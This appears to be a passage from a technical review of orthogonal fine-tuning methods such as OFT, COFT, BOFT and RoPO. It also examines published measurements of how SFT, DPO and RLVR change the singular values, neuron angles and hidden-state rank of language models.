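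Training from scratch shows how much freedom the constraint leaves. In *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training*, Liu, Lin and colleagues froze the neurons of randomly initialised networks and learned only a rotation for each layer and an ordinary output layer. The networks became good classifiers. Each rotated layer kept exactly the neuron lengths and angles of its random starting point, so those quantities cannot have determined what the network could do. They may still help to preserve knowledge when training starts from a good model and moves the weights only a little, but in that case the knowledge might survive because the movement is small.

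### Constrained OFT

Constrained OFT (COFT), from the same paper as OFT, limits the movement explicitly. It keeps $R$ orthogonal and adds the condition

$$\|R - I\| \le \epsilon.$$

If the norm is the spectral norm, which measures the largest stretch a matrix applies to any vector, then $\|R - I\| = 2\sin(\theta_{\max}/2)$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle by which $R$ turns any plane. Bounding this norm by $\epsilon = 0.0175$ therefore limits $\theta_{\max}$ to about 1 degree. The weights move by at most $\epsilon\|W\|_F$, and the layer's output for an input $x$ changes by at most $\epsilon\,\sigma_{\max}\|x\|$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$.

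This bounds drift, but only one layer at a time. Each layer applies its own rotation to input that earlier layers have already changed, and later layers can amplify the result. Qiu and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as a setting to tune. In their image experiments, a small $\epsilon$ kept the model close to its pretrained behaviour and a large one made COFT resemble plain OFT. They describe COFT as more stable than OFT, though the final scores were close. When the models drew faces to match given landmark positions, the average error was 6.92 for COFT, 7.07 for OFT and 7.68 for LoRA.

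### Building an orthogonal matrix

Ordinary gradient descent would change the entries of $R$ independently and soon break the condition $R^\top R = I$. The usual remedy is to compute $R$ from parameters that training can change freely. A $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. For $d = 4096$, that is 8,386,560, about half the number of entries in a square weight matrix of the same size.

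OFT uses the Cayley transform,

$$R = (I + Q)(I - Q)^{-1}, \qquad Q^\top = -Q.$$

A matrix with $Q^\top = -Q$ is skew-symmetric, which means its diagonal is zero and each entry above the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image below. The transpose of $R$ is $(I + Q)^{-1}(I - Q)$. The factors of $R$ and $R^\top$ commute, so they cancel in $R^\top R$ and leave $I$. In two dimensions, $Q$ contains a single free number $q$, and $R$ rotates the plane by $2\arctan q$. Training starts at $q = 0$, which gives no rotation, while $q = 1$ gives 90 degrees and $q = 100$ gives 178.9. The transform never produces a reflection or a rotation of exactly 180 degrees, but it can come arbitrarily close to $-I$.

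COFT applies its radius constraint to $Q$. The Cayley formula gives $R - I = 2Q(I - Q)^{-1}$, and multiplying by $(I - Q)^{-1}$ never lengthens a vector, so $\|R - I\| \le 2\|Q\|$. Keeping $\|Q\|$ below $\epsilon/2$ therefore keeps $\|R - I\|$ below $\epsilon$. Whenever a training step takes $Q$ outside the permitted ball, the algorithm moves it back to the edge.

A Householder reflection, $I - 2uu^\top$ with $u$ of length 1, reverses the direction $u$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation* (2024) trains a product $R$ of $r$ such reflections, which is a rotation when $r$ is even. Since $RW = W + (R - I)W$, and $R - I$ has a rank of at most $r$, the method is also a form of low-rank adaptation. $R$ doesn't change any vector perpendicular to all $r$ reflection vectors, so eight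 reflections in 4,096 dimensions preserve a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. In the remaining directions, $R$ can still rotate vectors by up to 180 degrees.

A Givens rotation turns the plane of two coordinate axes by an angle $\theta$ and leaves the other axes fixed, so it has one parameter. The 2024 version of RoPO builds its orthogonal matrix from these rotations. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*, prove that in $d$ dimensions, $d - 1$ Givens rotations can carry any vector to any other of the same length. They conclude that $d - 1$ angles can express every rotation, but this does not follow. In three dimensions, two angles can carry the north pole of a globe to any point on its surface, but a third is needed to set how far the globe turns about that point. The correct number for an arbitrary rotation is up to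 $d(d-1)/2$, as given in *Efficient coordinate-descent for orthogonal matrices through Givens rotations* (2013).

OFT saves parameters by making $R$ block-diagonal. It divides the $d$ coordinates into groups of $b$ and rotates each group separately, which takes $d(b-1)/2$ parameters. The whole matrix is still orthogonal, so every result about the Gram matrix still holds, but it can't mix coordinates from different groups. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, object that grouping coordinates by their index is arbitrary. Their method, BOFT, multiplies several sparse orthogonal matrices, each with a different grouping, in the pattern of the fast Fourier transform. If each matrix groups the coordinates in pairs and $d = 4096$, twelve matrices let every coordinate influence every other.

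The savings for a square layer of width 4,096 are large:

| Construction | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|
| Every rotation (full Cayley) | 8,386,560 |
| LoRA with rank 8, for comparison | 65,536 |
| Block-diagonal, blocks of 32 | 63,488 |
| Eight Householder reflections | 32,768 |
| Butterfly, twelve factors of 2 × 2 blocks | 24,576 |
| Chain of $d - 1$ Givens rotations | 4,095 |

A rotation with few parameters can still move the weights a long way. Rotating 2,048 separate pairs of coordinates takes only 2,048 angles, and setting all of them to 180 degrees gives $-I$, which reverses the sign of every coordinate.

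### Matrices that are only nearly orthogonal

The Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse, which is slow for large matrices and can be numerically unstable. The faster version of OFT replaces the inverse with the first few terms of the series $I + Q + Q^2 + \dots$, which converges when the norm of $Q$ is below 1, meaning rotations of less than 90 degrees. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so it only approximately preserves lengths and angles.

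Zhao and colleagues measured the error as $\|A^\top A - I\|$, where $A$ is the matrix the software actually uses. Across 5,184 blocks in models trained with the standard settings, it ranged from about 0.0000001 to 0.014. An error of 0.01 means that $A$ lengthens some vectors by up to half a percent, so the approximation was good in these runs. Using more terms did not always reduce the error. The default setting was less accurate than one with fewer terms on all three language tasks they examined, because the largest error terms cancel for some series lengths and not for others.

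Zhao and colleagues' own method trains $W(I + S)$, where $S$ is skew-symmetric, and does not keep $I + S$ exactly orthogonal at every step. Since $(I + S)^\top(I + S) = I - S^2$, the error is exactly $\|S\|^2$. When $\|S\|$ reaches 0.1, the method replaces $I + S$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix, folds that into the weights and resets $S$ to zero. In one comparison, a model trained without these corrections lost 10.82 points more on a test of general capability than a model corrected once per epoch. Replacing the uncorrected model's final transform with the nearest orthogonal matrix recovered only 0.24 points, even though it restored the lengths, angles and singular values of the pretrained weights, apart from rounding. Orthogonality during training therefore evidently mattered in this experiment.

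### Rotating on both sides

Two methods use $RWP$, with a trainable orthogonal matrix on each side of $W$. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, POET, for pretraining. It cites a theorem that explains the choice of form. For non-square matrices, every linear map that always preserves the largest singular value has the form $RWP$, so this is the most general linear way to keep the singular values fixed.

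POET starts from random weights and learns only the rotations of each matrix. A Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way reached a perplexity of 13.70 on held-out text, compared with 14.73 with the standard optimiser AdamW (lower perplexity means better prediction). Splitting the trainable parameters equally between $R$ and $P$ worked better than giving them all to $R$, so fixing the neuron angles made pretraining less effective. The rotations were also large. In the seven learned matrices tracked, the angle by which each turned a fixed random vector settled at around 50 degrees, which moved the vector by more than 80% of its length.

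Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues note that POET does not keep the energy exactly constant. They show that it stays low on average if the initial weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, because rotating a matrix of such weights on either side leaves its distribution unchanged. This argument does not apply to fine-tuning, since pretrained weights are no longer random draws.

Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues (2025), in *HOFT*, apply the two-sided form to fine-tuning and build both matrices from Householder reflections. They correctly argue that one orthogonal matrix cannot reach every matrix with the same singular values as $W$, while two can. But they also assume that equal singular values mean equal hyperspherical energy. The pair of neurons that moved from 90 to 11.4 degrees apart is a counterexample. HOFT preserves the singular values but still allows the angles between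 neurons to shrink. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, it averaged 87.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 87.0% for LoRA, and 88.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 89.2% for LoRA.

### Other constraints called orthogonal

Rotating the weights is different from requiring each new update to be perpendicular to directions that earlier tasks used, as several methods for learning a series of tasks do. Orthogonal gradient descent, for example, moves the parameters only at right angles to the gradients of earlier tasks, so that those tasks' losses do not change to first order. O-LoRA, from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), uses the earlier tasks' LoRA matrices instead of storing those gradients. If $B_i$ is the tall matrix from an earlier task and $B_t$ the new one, the goal is $B_i^\top B_t = 0$. As *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual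 Learning* (2025) explains, O-LoRA penalises the squared entries of $B_i^\top B_t$, so the condition may hold only approximately.

Suppose an earlier task relied on an input $x$. An additive update $\Delta$ leaves the layer's response to $x$ unchanged if $\Delta^\top x = 0$, even if it changes the angles between neurons. A rotation $R$ preserves all those angles, but if $W$ is square and invertible, it changes the response to $x$ unless $Rx = x$. Constraints like O-LoRA's therefore protect chosen behaviour, but they require some record of what to protect. *PLATE* (2026) also proves that if protection is only approximate, so that permitted updates can still change the outputs on old inputs, some permitted update makes the model worse at the old task.

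Another constraint keeps the weight matrix itself orthogonal, so that $W^\top W = I$. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) distinguishes this from learning orthogonal transformations of pretrained weights. The constraint puts every pair of neurons at 90 degrees and sets every singular value to 1. Imposing it on a pretrained layer would erase the arrangement of neurons that OFT is designed to keep.

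## Measurements of weights before and after post-training

The claim that DPO makes neurons collapse rests on a few measurements of hyperspherical energy, which rises when neurons crowd together. The RoPO papers use these measurements to justify the rotation constraint. Two studies of public models have since examined how far post-training moves the weights and what it does to their singular values. Neither measured energy, so comparing them with the RoPO results requires some geometry.

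### RoPO's pilot measurements

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* hypothesises that the angles between neurons encode some of a model's knowledge, and that disturbing them in training should therefore damage the model. The researchers trained a language model with DPO at several values of $\beta$ and added up the absolute changes in energy across layers. The total was generally larger when $\beta$ was smaller. At $\beta = 0.1$ they also examined each layer's query, key and value matrices. Energy rose in the middle and high layers, most clearly in the query and value matrices, and changed erratically in the low layers.

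They interpreted the rise as crowding and the fluctuation as a severe disruption of angles that destroys knowledge. On this interpretation, almost any change in the low layers would have supported the hypothesis. The main text does not name the model they measured.

Yang and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT, and report the energy of the query and value matrices in the two lowest layers, 0 and 1. SFT reduced the energy, while DPO raised it, especially at small $\beta$. They conclude that SFT spreads the neurons more evenly as the model learns, while over-optimisation by DPO damages the knowledge stored in their angles.

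The two sets of results do not match well. In the first, energy rose in the middle and high layers but did not change in a consistent direction in the low ones. The second shows a rise in the two lowest layers and covers no others. The models or training settings may have differed, or these two layers may happen to be ones where energy rose. Yang and colleagues give no reason for choosing them, and two layers are too few to establish a pattern in a model with 32, such as Mistral-7B.

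They also present a t-SNE plot of the query neurons in layer 0, and observe that the neurons lie more densely along the vertical axis after DPO. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together when it plots high-dimensional points on a plane, but it does not preserve longer distances or density. Its axes have no meaning, because its objective depends only on the distances between the plotted points. Rotating the plot by 90 degrees would give an equally good plot, with the same neurons lying more densely along the horizontal axis.

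The link with $\beta$ is also weak evidence about cause. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, and a model that moves further usually changes more in energy, answer length and most other respects. Energy and over-optimisation could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. Separating them would require an experiment that holds the energy fixed while the outputs drift equally far, or one that changes the energy without further preference training.

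### Singular values across 29 training stages

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared public models before and after 29 stages of post-training. The models come from eight families and have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The stages include SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The paper examined seven weight matrices in every layer, four from attention and three from the feed-forward network.

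They measured the size of the weight change as $\|W_1 - W_0\|_F / \|W_0\|_F$, where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the weights before and after a stage. For each matrix, they also found the singular value that changed most and divided that change by the matrix's largest singular value. They computed several measures of rank, including an entropy-based effective rank, but report results for each stage only for *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Stable rank equals $k$ when a matrix has $k$ equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero. These measures describe the rank of weight matrices and do not show how widely hidden states spread.

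Three of the series contain a separate DPO stage after SFT:

| Model and stage | Weight change | Largest singular-value change | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 3.8% | 0.25% | 181.0 → 181.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.7% | 0.03% | 181.2 → 181.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | 0.6% | 0.04% | 176.6 → 176.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DPO | 0.03% | 0.01% | 176.3 → 176.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT | 7.3% | 0.62% | 140.7 → 140.6 |
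| OLMo-2-7B, DPO | 0.2% | 0.02% | 140.6 → 140.5 |

The singular-value changes and stable ranks are averages over all matrices. The Mistral model after DPO is Zephyr-7B-beta. Some of RoPO's main experiments use the same base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. In a fourth series, OLMo-3-7B, DPO and reinforcement learning together changed the weights by 0.2% and changed no singular value by more than 0.02% on average.

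Qi and colleagues also report that the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training exceeds 0.9999 for every stage. The largest singular values dominate this measure, so it can stay close to 1 even if the small ones change greatly. If a matrix has the singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1 and training reduces the last three to zero, the cosine is still 0.99985. The largest change in any singular value is a stricter measure. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values and a stable rank of 181, a typical singular value is about a fifth of the largest, so a change of 0.03% of the largest is small even compared with a typical one.

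### Why small updates keep the spectrum

To see which part of an update changes the singular values, Qi and colleagues use the singular value decomposition $W_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$. With neurons as columns, the columns of $U$ are directions in the layer's input and those of $V$ directions in its output. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which set how strongly each input direction drives its matching output direction. The update in these coordinates is

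$$P = U^\top (W_1 - W_0) V.$$

A diagonal entry of $P$ strengthens or weakens an existing connection, and to first order it equals the change in the corresponding singular value. An off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to a different output direction. Qi and colleagues call this *rotation*. If the matrix is not square, part of the update can also lie outside these coordinates, in directions that the layer did not previously read from or write to. They call this part *routing*.

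For example, the neurons (3, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and form a matrix with singular values 3 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the first neuron's length changes the larger singular value to 3.1 and leaves the angle at 90 degrees. Moving the second neuron to (0.1, 1) instead changes each singular value by only about 0.06%, but reduces the angle to 84.3 degrees. In this example, the singular values barely change when the angle does, and the RoPO paper was looking for changes in angle.

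For a square matrix of width 4,096, $P$ has 16.8 million entries, of which only 4,096 are on the diagonal. An update in a random direction would therefore put about 0.02% of its squared norm on the diagonal. If that update were as large as the one from Mistral's DPO stage, which was 0.7% of the weights' norm, it would change singular values by at most about 0.01% of the largest singular value. The measured figure was 0.03%. The singular values therefore stayed nearly fixed mainly because the DPO update was small, and there is no sign that its direction helped preserve them.

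The largest singular-value change was small relative to the weight change under both SFT and DPO. For every 1% of weight change, it was about 0.07% under SFT and 0.04% under DPO in Mistral, and about 0.08% under SFT and 0.10% under DPO in OLMo-2.

### Removing the change in singular values

To test whether the diagonal part affects performance, Qi and colleagues removed it from each finished update and ran the resulting model on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 stages that had improved the average score by at least one point, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. For example, DPO raised Qwen2.5-Math from 43.5% to 49.7%, and the model scored 49.8% with the diagonal part removed.

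Removing the diagonal part is a weak test for DPO, because that part made up at most about 0.1% of the update's squared size. As a control, Qi and colleagues removed a random part of the same size. Outside two unusually large SFT stages, neither removal had an effect beyond noise, so the control could not show whether the diagonal part mattered less than a random one.

The two large stages gave opposite results. In one, which trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning, removing the diagonal part lowered performance by 4.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the other, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, removing the diagonal part lowered performance by 20.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 5.0. Without the diagonal part, the smaller model often got stuck repeatedly reconsidering its answer, and it used the word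 "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. Changes in singular values can therefore matter when training moves the weights far enough.

The DPO stage that produced Zephyr is not among the 25, because the score fell from 5.7% to 3.1%. Qi and colleagues regard differences at this level as close to noise. If the decline is real, it happened with almost no change in the singular values.

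### RLVR compared with SFT

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured rotation as well as singular values. For rotation, they computed the angles between the subspaces spanned by the top $k$ singular directions before and after training. For singular values, they divided the norm of the change by the norm of the original values. RLVR rotated the subspaces little and left the singular values nearly unchanged, while SFT changed both substantially more.

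They found the same small changes in two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model. This adds a fourth model family to the evidence that DPO barely changes singular values in public models.

The explanation that Zhu and colleagues offer for RLVR begins with the KL divergence. Each training step uses answers sampled from the current model and keeps the next model close to it. If every direction in which the weights move has at least a minimum effect on the outputs, a small KL divergence implies a small weight change $\Delta W$. Standard results then limit what the change can do:

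$$|\sigma_k(W_0 + \Delta W) - \sigma_k(W_0)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin\Theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k(W_0) - \sigma_{k+1}(W_0)}.$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update, $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of a matrix, and $\Theta_k$ is the largest angle by which the leading $k$-dimensional subspace turns. The second bound is useful only where neighbouring singular values are well separated. In a matrix with thousands of singular values, most are so close to their neighbours that the bound allows any angle.

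Both inequalities apply to every update, including those from SFT, so they do not explain why RLVR should behave differently from an equally small amount of SFT. They also cover only one step at a time, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change. The explanation fits DPO less well than RLVR, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and its loss contains no KL divergence.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the pretrained weights influence which weights RLVR changes. Five RLVR runs from the same model changed many of the same stored weights, even though their data and algorithms differed. To test this explanation, they rotated or reordered parts of some attention layers without changing the model's outputs, then trained again. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. But rotating a matrix spreads each old entry over many new ones, and reordering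 moves entries to new positions, so the overlap could disappear even if training made the same change in the new coordinates.

Rounding also affects how many weights appear to change. The models store weights in bfloat16, a coarse number format in which a weight must change by at least about 0.2% for its stored value to change. In one series based on Qwen3-8B, SFT left 0.6% of the stored weights unchanged, while the later reinforcement learning left 69.5% unchanged. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

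### Where the two studies agree and clash

Both studies find tiny spectral changes after reinforcement learning and DPO. Zhu and colleagues say that SFT distorts the spectrum, whereas Qi and colleagues call post-training as a whole almost spectrum-preserving. For the Qwen3-8B series, which both studies examined, this difference comes mostly from the choice of measure. If training shrinks every singular value by 8%, the cosine similarity that Qi and colleagues emphasise remains exactly 1, while the measure that Zhu and colleagues use gives a change of 8%.

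Qi and colleagues' stricter measure supports the contrast between the two stages. In this series, SFT changed singular values by an average of 8.6% of the largest singular value, and the later reinforcement learning changed them by 0.02%. But SFT also changed the weights by 29%, compared with 0.2% for reinforcement learning. Relative to the size of the weight update, SFT's change to the singular values was only about three times as large as reinforcement learning's.

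The findings are harder to reconcile in a second shared case, a Qwen3-14B model that another group had trained separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues find that the two methods changed the weights in clearly different ways, but Qi and colleagues find nearly identical changes, each about 8% of the weights' norm, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between their off-diagonal parts. Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on the direction of the update when data and compute are matched.

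However, the two studies name different starting points. Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B, which has already had post-training, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base. If Qi and colleagues subtracted the wrong model, both of their updates would contain the large difference between those two starting points, which would make them look alike. This is only a possible explanation, but the studies also disagree about the starting point of a web-research model, the only other model in which Qi and colleagues found a large change after reinforcement learning without prior SFT. None of the DPO results in the table depends on these models.

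### How far the angles can have moved

The changes in angle that the RoPO papers describe can occur even when the spectrum is nearly fixed. The size of the update limits them more directly. If a neuron changes by a fraction $\epsilon$ of its length, its direction turns by at most $\arcsin \epsilon$. In Mistral's DPO stage $\epsilon$ was 0.007 overall, so a neuron that changed by this fraction turned by at most 0.4 degrees, and the angle between two such neurons changed by at most 0.8 degrees. The limit on the angle between two neurons is about 0.2 degrees for OLMo-2 and about 0.03 degrees for Qwen2.5-Math.

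These figures assume that training changed every neuron by the same proportion, but it could have changed a few much more. Even so, if the neurons have equal lengths, at most 0.16% of those in the Mistral model (about seven in every 4,096) can have turned by 10 degrees or more.

Small updates can measurably raise the energy, especially through neurons that were nearly duplicates before DPO. If every pair in a layer of perpendicular neurons moved 0.8 degrees closer, the energy would rise by 0.7%. The actual limit is far lower, because a neuron cannot move that far towards thousands of perpendicular neurons at once. But a pair that was already one degree apart could close to 0.2 degrees, which would raise its contribution to the energy from 115 to 573.

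The stable rank separately rules out a general crowding of the neurons. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons of length 1 and stable rank $s$. The squared length of their sum is at most $n\sigma_{\max}^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, and $\sigma_{\max}^2 = n/s$. The average cosine between two different neurons therefore satisfies

$$\text{average cosine} \le \frac{n/s - 1}{n - 1}.$$

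With 4,096 neurons and a stable rank of 181, the average cosine between neurons can be at most 0.005. An average of 0.1 would require a stable rank of 10 or less. Mistral's average stable rank was 181 after DPO, so the neurons in a typical layer cannot have crowded together nearly that much unless they differ greatly in length.

The measurements are therefore compatible if DPO raised the energy slightly, but they conflict with the idea that a whole layer's neurons collapse into a few directions. RoPO's DPO runs may have moved the weights further than Zephyr's did, and developers tend to release models that work well, so public checkpoints may not show what happens under severe over-optimisation. Computing the energy of Zephyr and of the SFT model it came from would give a direct comparison on public weights.

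### What a constraint can still add

If ordinary DPO hardly changes the singular values, fixing them should make little difference to a typical run. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the constraint removes only 4,096 of the 16.8 million independent directions available to a small update. It could matter more in long or aggressive training, where the singular values would otherwise change. It might also prevent some improvements. Some of the gains in the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs depended on new singular values, although a model trained under the constraint from the start might have achieved them another way.

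RoPO's constraint fixes the angles between neurons rather than the singular values. This rules out about half of all directions for a small update even when the rotation matrix is unrestricted, and RoPO's compact rotation matrices rule out many more. The constraint can therefore change what the model learns even if ordinary training would have left the singular values unchanged.

Qi and colleagues attribute most of the gains to rotation and routing together, and routing alone often preserved at least as much of the performance as rotation alone. Their results therefore do not show that RoPO's kind of rotation is sufficient. RoPO rotates only the input side of $W$, whereas a small off-diagonal update to a square matrix with distinct singular values generally corresponds to rotations on both sides, which can change the angles between neurons.

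Orthogonality also does not limit how far the weights can move at this scale. DPO moved Mistral's weights by 0.7%, and a rotation can move them by up to 200%. A small movement can still have a large effect. Qwen2.5-Math gained 6.2 points from a weight change of 0.03%. If RoPO reduces over-optimisation, the likely reasons are which directions it permits, how few parameters it trains and how far its training settings let them move. Experiments that fix singular values during training or restore singular vectors afterwards can help separate these effects.

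## Measurements of hidden states before and after post-training

DPO barely changes the weights of public models, but even a small change can alter hidden states. If preference training causes representation collapse, hidden states should vary less in the DPO model than in the SFT model. Few researchers have measured this, and the two groups that report whether DPO increases or decreases this variety disagree.

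### Effective rank rises under DPO and falls under RLVR

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model built from Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They reran the SFT and DPO stages with the published settings to obtain intermediate checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they computed effective rank from the last layer's hidden states for the last token of each text. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They plot these values but do not give the numbers, and they report no repeat runs for this model.

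They explain the rise under DPO by rewriting its loss. Let $a$ and $b$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

$$\sigma(a - b) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b},$$

which is the form of a contrastive loss with one negative example. Contrastive losses train image models to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and effective rank tends to rise as the model learns more features that separate them. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO has a similar effect.

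The identity is correct, but the analogy to contrastive image losses is loose. Those losses usually compare representation vectors, so crowded vectors raise the loss directly. DPO compares two scores, and a model could widen the gap between them by moving its hidden states along a single direction. Effective rank also rose during SFT, which uses no rejected answers, so the rise doesn't require a contrastive loss.

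For RLVR, they compared the fall in rank with pass@$k$. They drew $N = 512$ answers to each problem and counted the $c$ correct ones. The estimate for one problem is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

where the fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the 512 are all wrong. A problem with only two correct answers contributes 0.06 to pass@16 but 0.75 to pass@256. A high $k$ therefore gives much more credit for problems that the model solves only occasionally.

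After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its DPO starting point at pass@16 on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, but lost to it at pass@256. This fits the idea that RLVR makes the model more reliable on some problems and less likely to find rare solutions to others. The result doesn't show that the fall in rank caused the loss at pass@256, and Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

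A rise in effective rank under DPO isn't necessarily an improvement either. During pretraining, effective rank and accuracy on SciQ science questions were negatively correlated in all six models tested, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89. Li and colleagues also link the rise under SFT and DPO to greater sensitivity to the training data, but they tested this only with SFT, by training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one dialogue dataset. Starting from a later pretraining checkpoint improved the loss on held-out examples from that dataset, while the loss on a different dataset levelled off or got slightly worse.

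### A report of collapse over several stages

Liu, Chen and colleagues report the opposite for preference training. They say it increases *anisotropy*, the average cosine similarity among hidden states, because it directly increases preference margins. Their evidence is a heatmap comparing training objectives, and their tables give no figures for DPO. Their explanation is also incomplete, because a model can widen the margin by moving the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers in opposite directions, which would make them less alike. Both groups reason from DPO's comparison of two answers, but one expects expansion and the other expects hidden states to align.

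Their most detailed results come from four successive SFT stages on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After each stage, they measured the hidden states on a fixed set of texts, then trained the checkpoint on an unfamiliar task with a small fixed budget. The checkpoint's score on that task is the future-learning score.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank, as a share of dimensions | Anisotropy | Score on trained tasks | Future-learning score |
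|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| After general SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| After code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| After safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

None of these stages is DPO. The figures would still matter if they showed that losing rank makes a model harder to train, but they can't separate the effect of rank from that of the amount of training. Across the five rows, the future-learning score has a correlation of 0.99 with effective rank and −0.985 with the number of completed stages.

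The documentation is also thin. Liu and colleagues say they used three random seeds for the core runs, but their tables have no error bars. They list confidence intervals and controls with equal numbers of training tokens as necessary evidence, yet the table above has neither. They describe a package of code and settings but don't link to it, and they don't name the training datasets. They also write that the score on trained tasks improves monotonically, although it falls from 67.5 to 66.9 after code SFT.

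The initial effective rank is surprisingly high. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 hidden dimensions, so 0.74 means the variance is effectively spread over about 1,140 of them. No single direction could then account for more than about 8% of the variance. Yet Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few common directions dominate the hidden states of language models. Until someone reproduces these numbers, they justify little more than running the experiment again.

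*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026), a better documented study, finds that SFT can make later training harder in one model but not in another. Aphale and Liu trained two coding models for different numbers of SFT epochs, then applied GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They used three seeds and published their code. Before GRPO, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls as the model becomes more certain of one token.

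| Model and length of SFT | Entropy before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.0 epochs | 0.227 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 5.8 epochs | 0.120 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 1.0 epochs | 0.399 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 5.8 epochs | 0.185 | 0.888 |

GRPO scores several answers to the same problem and learns from the differences. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the group provides no signal. With binary rewards, this happens at least half the time once the model's chance of a correct answer falls below 8.3%. The Qwen model with the longest SFT fell below that level early in GRPO, while the DeepSeek models stayed far above it. This explanation concerns narrow outputs and does not require hidden states to lose rank. The damage to Qwen may also be smaller than the table suggests. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 answers per problem after GRPO,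 pass@10 was 0.597 for the shortest SFT and 0.553 for the longest.

### SFT across the layers

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared public base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each text and used up to 1,000 texts from each of several benchmarks.

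Effective rank followed nearly the same curve across the layers of the base and SFT models. In OLMo-2-13B, it stayed at about 0.05 through the middle layers and fell below 0.01 in roughly the last fifth. These values must be fractions of some maximum, since the formula never gives less than 1. The fall in the last layers is already present in the base model, so a researcher who examined only the SFT model might mistake it for damage done by SFT.

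In OLMo-2-32B, the CKA between the base and SFT models stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance between the two models' average hidden states was below 1 in most layers and above 12 at the end. SFT therefore moved the last layers' hidden states much more than it changed how many directions they used. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out DPO and RLHF, so their study doesn't show whether preference training follows the same pattern.

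### Newer measurements under DPO

Training runs differ even with the same data and settings, because of random choices such as the order of examples. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether post-training changes hidden states by more than this random variation. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a small number of active features chosen from a large fixed list. For Qwen3-1.7B, they recorded which features in layer 14 tended to be active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the distance between two models as the number of links found in only one of them, divided by the number found in either.

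| Training | Distance from the starting model | Distance between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 |

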